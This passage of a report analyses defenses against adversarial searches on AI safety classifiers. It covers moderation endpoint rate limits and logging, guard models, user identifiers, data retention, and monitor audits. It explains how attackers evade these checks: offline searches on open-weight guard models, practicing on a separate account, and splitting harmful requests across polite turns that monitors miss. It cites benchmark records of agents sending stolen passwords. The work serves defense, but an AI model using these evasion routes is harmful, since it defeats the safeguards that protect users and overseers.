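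| Classifier | AUC, each prompt alone | AUC, user's most suspicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained on the attack | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

To see why the buffer helps, suppose a user mixes 20 harmful prompts with 380 harmless ones. On average, one or two of the last 30 prompts would be harmful. If suspicion scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a scorer with an AUC of 0.76 would rank about six harmful prompts in the top 30. The classifier still has to recognize a pattern in six prompts out of 30, which may explain why the larger model benefited more from the buffer.

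Under the same assumption about the scores, a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would catch only about 21% of harmful users at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 6% at 0.1%. Brown and colleagues found that mixing in more harmless prompts still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier they tried. The harmless users in their test also asked about sensitive subjects, which most real customers rarely do, and this made detection harder. However, the test also assumed that the service could trace all of a user's prompts to one person, which made detection easier.

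### Monitors that add up suspicion

A monitor can also try to detect a harmful request that builds up over one conversation. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited a published method that reviews the whole conversation after every turn and decides whether to stop it. The method's designers had reported that it stopped 93% of attacks on their own benchmark. They had not specified how to combine evidence from successive turns, so Pratap et al. used the CUSUM rule, applying it to a score for how harmful each turn looked instead of a count of flags.

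The audit ran 1,000 four-turn conversations with each of six downloadable language models. The attacks spread a forbidden request over several polite messages. The models complied in 42.10% of the 6,000 conversations, but the monitor raised an alarm in only 13.82%, and in many of those the model had not complied.

| Outcome | Conversations | Alarms | Share with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model complied | 2,526 | 306 | 12.1% |
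| Model did not comply | 3,474 | 523 | 15.1% |

The monitor was thus slightly less likely to raise an alarm when an attack had succeeded. Its alarm rate also had little relation to how vulnerable a model was. DeepSeek-r1 complied in 75.7% of conversations and the monitor raised an alarm in 12.7%, while Gemma 4 complied in 21.0% and the monitor raised an alarm in 26.8%.

Pratap and colleagues attribute the failure to the scores. CUSUM detects a change quickly if an attack's turns add evidence on average, but polite, harmless-looking turns add none. By the time the conversation as a whole looks harmful, the model has often already complied.

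The audit probably overstates the false alarms, because it counts an alarm as false whenever the model did not comply, even if the user was attempting an attack. It may also understate what a better monitor could do, because its results pool two ways of scoring turns, a keyword search and a language model, and the keyword search would miss any request that avoided the listed words. The low detection rate applies to the audit's version of the method, with its particular scores, and may not hold for other monitors that read a whole conversation.

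Monitors did much better in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026), which tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 records of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. In some records, the user had split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on these split tasks. An agent eventually has to do something harmful to complete such a task, which gives a monitor clearer evidence than a polite question does.

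Recognizing a harmful record is easier than stopping the harm in time, so Pramod and colleagues also measured whether a monitor's first alarm came after the agent first committed to a harmful act and before it completed its goal. In one record, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt harmless work, and an alarm at message 71 would come after the agent had sent the passwords. Every configuration did poorly by this measure on the split tasks. The benchmark allowed monitors to raise false alarms on up to 10% of harmless records, 200 times the share of harmless queries that Anthropic's classifiers refused.

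## What moderation endpoints and downloadable guard models can and cannot monitor

The monitors in the previous section assume that somebody records the queries and knows roughly who sent them. Whether anybody does depends on how an operator runs its safety classifier. The operator can call a hosted moderation endpoint, rely on a classifier that a provider has built into a chat product or API, or download an open-weight guard model (one whose weights are public) and run it on its own servers. An attacker can often choose among the same options, and may search for adversarial inputs on one deployment of a classifier to use them against another.

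| Arrangement | Who sees the queries in a search | Who can connect them to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted moderation endpoint | the provider, and the app's developer if the search goes through an app | the app's developer |
| Classifier built into a product | the provider, and the developer of any app built on it | whoever runs the user accounts |
| Open-weight guard model, searched offline | only the attacker | nobody |

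Some publishers and platforms face this choice now. Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity, will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### Hosted moderation endpoints

According to OpenAI's *Create moderation*, a request to the moderation endpoint contains the text or images to classify and, optionally, the name of the model. It has no field to identify the end user. The response gives an overall verdict, a yes or no for each of 13 categories such as harassment and violence, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. In the sample response, the harassment score is 0.8189693396524255, which is precise enough to show the effect of changing a single word.

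Other providers return coarser results. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety sorts content into several severity levels per category (*Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*). Google's Model Armor reports whether each filter found a match (sample response in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*), and the customer decides whether low, medium or high confidence counts as a match (Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*).

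The table shows documented rate limits from OpenAI's *omni-moderation* and Microsoft's *Lab 3.4 Content Safety with Azure AI Foundry before production*, a workshop guide. OpenAI automatically raises a customer's tier as they send more requests and spend more. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of a word long.

| Service and tier | Requests a minute | Requests a day | Tokens a minute |
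|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, free | 250 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| OpenAI, tier 1 | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| OpenAI, tier 5 | 5,000 | no limit listed | 500,000 |
| Azure, free | 300 | no limit listed | no limit listed |
| Azure, standard | 6,000 | no limit listed | no limit listed |

A free OpenAI account that sends posts of 100 tokens reaches the token limit first, at 100 posts a minute. That would barely delay a search of a few dozen queries, but a search as long as the 660,000-query one of February 2026 would take 132 days on a single free account. Price is not an obstacle. OpenAI charges nothing for moderation, and according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, the first 2 million tokens a month are free and each further million costs $0.10, so 100,000 queries of 100 tokens each would cost $0.80.

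Moderation endpoints differ from chat services mainly in what the provider stores and what a flag means. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for most of its API endpoints, but keeps none for the moderation endpoint. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety*, the service does not store texts or images during detection, apart from lists of blocked terms that customers upload. By contrast, Microsoft analyzes prompts and responses for its text-generating models to detect harmful content and signs of abuse. A provider that keeps no queries can still count how many each customer sends, but it has no stored queries to search for near-duplicates.

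The provider of a moderation endpoint would also learn less from storing queries than the provider of a chatbot would. Someone who draws 20 flags from a chatbot in an hour looks suspicious, but a forum sends its posts to a moderation endpoint because it expects some of them to be forbidden. Near-duplicates are common too, because spammers post the same advertisement from hundreds of accounts with small changes and developers test their own settings. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate their thresholds. A developer doing this might send hundreds of slightly different messages close to the threshold, much as an attacker would.

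The developer's key also hides individual users from the provider. Suppose a forum sends 50,000 posts a day under one key and the endpoint flags 1% of them, or 500. One member then tries 40 wordings of a forbidden post, and the endpoint flags half of them. The provider sees 520 flags instead of 500. Even if every post were independent, the daily count would typically vary by about 22 (the square root of 500), so the 20 extra flags fall within ordinary variation. The forum can see that one account has 20 flags in 40 posts, which is easy to notice. OpenAI accordingly leaves it to developers to act against accounts that submit flagged content.

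The forum loses this advantage if the attacker searches elsewhere. Anyone can open a developer account with the same moderation service, test wordings there and post only the one that passes. The forum then receives one unremarkable post, while the provider has processed the whole search but kept no record of its content. This is close to a transfer attack in which the practice model and the target are identical, so the finished wording will pass unless the forum uses stricter thresholds or other checks. The wording may also keep working for a long time, because the only dated version of the model that OpenAI lists is from September 2024.

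Developers who already send text to a language model can choose a form of moderation that allows more monitoring. OpenAI lets them request moderation scores when they request generated text. Such a request can include an identifier for the end user, and its content normally falls under the 30-day retention rule. This option doesn't help a forum that only wants to screen its members' posts.

### Classifiers built into a product

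When the classifier is part of a chat product or API, the provider sees every query to it and usually has a reason to treat flags as suspicious. OpenAI checks requests to GPT-5 and, if an organization repeatedly reaches high risk levels, returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. It currently restricts individual users over suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

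An organization may have millions of users, so OpenAI asks developers to send a safety identifier, a fixed code for each end user, with every request. It recommends hashing the user's email address or internal ID to create the code, so that OpenAI doesn't receive personal information. If OpenAI suspects a user of a violation, it can hold back that user's responses while it runs further checks, and if it is highly confident, it blocks the identifier. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, Anthropic and Meta also accept such identifiers.

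Developers supply the identifiers, which are optional. Identifiers help an honest developer isolate a dishonest user, but a developer who is running the search can invent a new one for every query, so the provider still needs limits on whole organizations. Even with an honest developer, an identifier is only as reliable as the account behind it. OpenAI urges developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows a session ID for people who try a product without logging in, and someone who can start new sessions freely would get a new identifier each time.

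An attacker is most likely to need many queries to the target when they can't obtain a copy of the classifier. Anthropic uses a probe, a small classifier that reads Claude's internal signals while it processes a conversation. Running the probe requires Claude's private weights, so nobody outside the company can practice on it. The probe also adds little computation because it reuses calculations Claude has already made. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first generation of classifiers.

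Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to defeat this system. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, a method that works for many forbidden questions. That is good evidence that the system resists human attackers, but the automated search of February 2026 used more than three times as many queries as all the testers combined. Because the classifier is secret, such a search has to send its queries to the provider, which then has a chance to notice it.

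### Offline searches on open-weight guard models

Anyone can download an open-weight guard model such as Llama Guard 3 and query it without rate limits. With the weights, an attacker can also calculate exact gradients instead of estimating them. Stateful defense assumes that the operator can observe the attacker's search, but here the operator's monitors have nothing to examine until the attacker submits the finished wording.

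Unlike a hosted endpoint, a guard model runs on the operator's own servers, so the operator can keep every live query, connect it to an account and avoid sending users' text to another company. How much this helps depends on how often a wording that an attacker found offline fails on the deployed system.

If each attempt independently passes with probability t, the attacker fails (1/t) − 1 times on average before succeeding. The image experiments described in the introduction provide two example values of t, 73.8% for an ordinary classifier and 14.4% for one trained on adversarial examples.

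| Chance that an offline attack transfers | Average failures before success | Chance that the first three attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 73.8% | 0.4 | 2% |
| 14.4% | 5.9 | 63% |

If every failure draws a flag, the sequential test in the previous section, at its strictest setting, would close an account after three failures in a row. It would stop 2% of attackers in the first case and 63% in the second, until they opened another account. Resistance to transfer and flag counting therefore strengthen each other. Rates for guard models could differ considerably from these image results, and an attacker's failures are probably not independent, since the next wording tried is likely to resemble the one that failed.

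There is reason to expect some transfer with text. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defenses, describes GCG, a method that uses gradients to build a string that, when added to a forbidden request, gets a model to answer it. These strings can also work on other language models and for other requests. But GCG targets the language model that answers, and a guard model is trained for a different task.

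Operators can try to make the deployed system different from the public one, so that an attacker who can't reproduce it must return to live queries, which the operator can monitor. How well this works depends on what the operator changes.

Keeping the threshold secret does little to stop an attacker who can run the guard model offline. Suppose the model's score runs from 0 to 1 and the operator blocks everything above 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold and can reword a message until it scores 0.01, which takes only computing time. The lower threshold also blocks every message from honest users that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

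Private fine-tuning, or further training on the operator's own examples, should change more. It considerably improved Llama Guard 3's detection of one attack in Brown and colleagues' tests. But the attacker starts from the same public weights, and the tuned model probably keeps many of the original's blind spots, since training on ordinary policy examples doesn't specifically target them. For images, training on adversarial examples reduced the transfer of attacks between models but also lowered accuracy somewhat. An operator could do something similar by searching for wordings that evade the public guard model and adding them to the training data.

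Extra layers of defense give the attacker more to get past. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the language model produces a harmful answer. If a wording found offline has a 70% chance of passing the deployed guard and an independent 20% chance of passing a separate private check, it passes both 14% of the time. However, the layers are often unequal. UK AISI got past the language model's own refusals with a basic human-written jailbreak and found this much easier than defeating the classifiers. A forum that screens posts has no language model to serve as a second layer, so it would need another classifier or human moderators.

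### How much the answers should reveal

Returning only a verdict, without scores, is among an operator's best-tested options. Against image classifiers, it made the best untargeted searches three or four times longer. UK AISI notes that it also blocks most earlier attack algorithms on text classifiers, though not UK AISI's own. Hiding scores therefore lengthens a search and gives a monitor more queries to examine, but does not prevent the search.

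Returning only verdicts would make work harder for developers, who use scores to set thresholds and decide which messages a person should review. As a compromise, a provider could return one of four levels, which would give the caller at most 2 bits of information per query, compared with 1 bit for a verdict. Even rounding scores to two decimal places would hide most of the tiny changes that guide a search. Apps can already hide the provider's scores from their own users by keeping them on the server and showing only whether a message passed. These measures don't help if the attacker can download the classifier.

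### Who gets counted

The forum example supports using end-user identifiers, because a search hidden among the forum's combined queries is obvious in one member's record. Direct evidence for identifiers is weaker. Sun and colleagues' simulation showed that separate records fail when attackers can create new accounts freely, so an identifier helps only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get.

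Identifiers also create a privacy risk that depends on how developers make them. If two apps hash the same email address the same way, they produce the same code, and the provider can follow that person across both. Anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all to find out whose code it is. Each app can prevent both problems by adding its own secret random value before hashing, but an attacker who uses two apps then looks like two different people. False alarms are harmful as well, because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier.

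A flag budget limits how many flags a customer may draw before losing access, and its effect depends on how flags are counted. Suppose a provider allows each organization 50 flags a week. A company that sends a million harmless queries a week would draw 500 flags at the 0.05% false refusal rate that Anthropic measured, and lose its access. A lone attacker could draw 49 every week without losing access. If the budget is instead a percentage of queries, the company keeps its access, but an attacker who uses the company's app is hidden in its traffic. A budget for each identifier avoids both problems as long as identifiers are reliable. Support for flag budgets comes from such calculations and from the sequential test, because the February 2026 search never faced account enforcement.

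OpenAI's seven-day period between warning a company and cutting off its access gives an honest company time to find the user responsible. But a dishonest company also learns from the warning that OpenAI has noticed it, and someone who needs only one working answer may get it within the week. Chen and colleagues' proposal to delay bans without any warning, described earlier, would reveal less about the detector but give honest customers no chance to correct a mistake. OpenAI's practice of holding back responses during further checks falls between the two, since it withholds a possibly dangerous answer but lets the user notice the pause.

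### Shared history, retention and privacy

The evidence for sharing history across customers comes from images, where Blacklight's single store caught nearly all the near-duplicates that the 2019 detector's separate records missed. On a moderation endpoint, a shared store would also match spam and viral posts from many unrelated platforms. If the provider refused every match, customers could also block and probe one another's submissions, as with images. The provider could avoid this by using matches only to alert its staff, but an attacker's search would then continue until they responded.

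Stateful monitoring requires the provider to keep some data, and there was open disagreement in 2026 about how much. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the safety systems compatible with such contracts judged each interaction alone. These stateless systems could not recognize repeated probing of safeguards or coordination between accounts.

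Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for business customers whose data it previously did not retain. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. Stored queries could reveal this kind of search. Neither company has published figures on how many searches retained data has helped it catch, so the case for a security benefit relies on reasoning rather than published results.

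The rule's drawbacks are better documented. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps private, refused to run its verified tests. Stored data can also be stolen or become subject to court orders. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted.

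Both companies then designed systems that leave the data with the customer. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing uses automated software to look for patterns across related interactions, which stay in storage the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar scheme that examines a rolling window of activity for serious misuse and stolen login credentials. Until that scheme is ready, Anthropic lets some organizations use its Fable models without data retention for their own internal applications, so it has no history of that use to search.

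When customers store their own data, monitoring software that reads one company's store can link accounts within that company, but it can't recognize a search spread over several companies unless fingerprints or alerts leave their stores. Hiding data from a company's staff is also different from hiding it from its software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that the monitoring software has to read the text wherever it is stored.

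Keeping only flagged content is another compromise. OpenAI's Safety Retention terms allow it to do this for particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. At the flag rates assumed for the sequential test, the retained data would include half of the queries in a search and almost none of the ordinary traffic. It would include nothing useful about decomposition attacks, which are not flagged.

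### Who reviews the alerts

Human reviewers who read the flagged exchanges can distinguish a novelist from an attacker more reliably than an automated count of flags. But at five minutes per exchange, reviewing the roughly 10,000 false alarms a day calculated earlier for a large service would occupy more than 100 full-time reviewers. Human review is therefore practical only after automated methods have narrowed the alarms to a few accounts or clusters.

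Review also exposes customers' text to people outside their organization. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read conversations and records each time they open one in a log they cannot alter. Its newer scheme sends alerts to the customer's own staff, who at banks and hospitals are often already cleared to read confidential records. This works well when the searcher is a rogue employee or a thief with stolen credentials. If the customer itself is running the search, the alerts go to the attacker, and the provider needs its own signal to act, such as the alert category that OpenAI receives.
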